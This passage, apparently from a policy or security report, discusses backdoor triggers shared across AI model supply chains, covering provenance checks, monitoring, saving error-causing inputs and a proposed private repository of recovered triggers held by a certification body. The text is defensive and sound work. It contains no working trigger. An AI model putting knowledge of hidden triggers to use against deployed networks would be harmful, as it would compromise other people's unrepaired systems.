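The second recommendation suits shared triggers because the safeguards cover different parts of the supply chain. Before an attack, provenance checks can reveal that two products were built from the same model, and monitoring can catch a trigger that every earlier test missed. Monitoring will work better if the organisation saves the inputs that cause surprising errors, since the trigger will be in them.

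A certification body could also make it safer to share triggers. It could keep a private collection of recovered triggers, test new models with them and tell each developer only whether the model responded. Developers could then check an inherited model without anyone publishing a trigger that still works on other people's products. The body would have to protect the collection, because a thief could use the triggers against any network not yet repaired.
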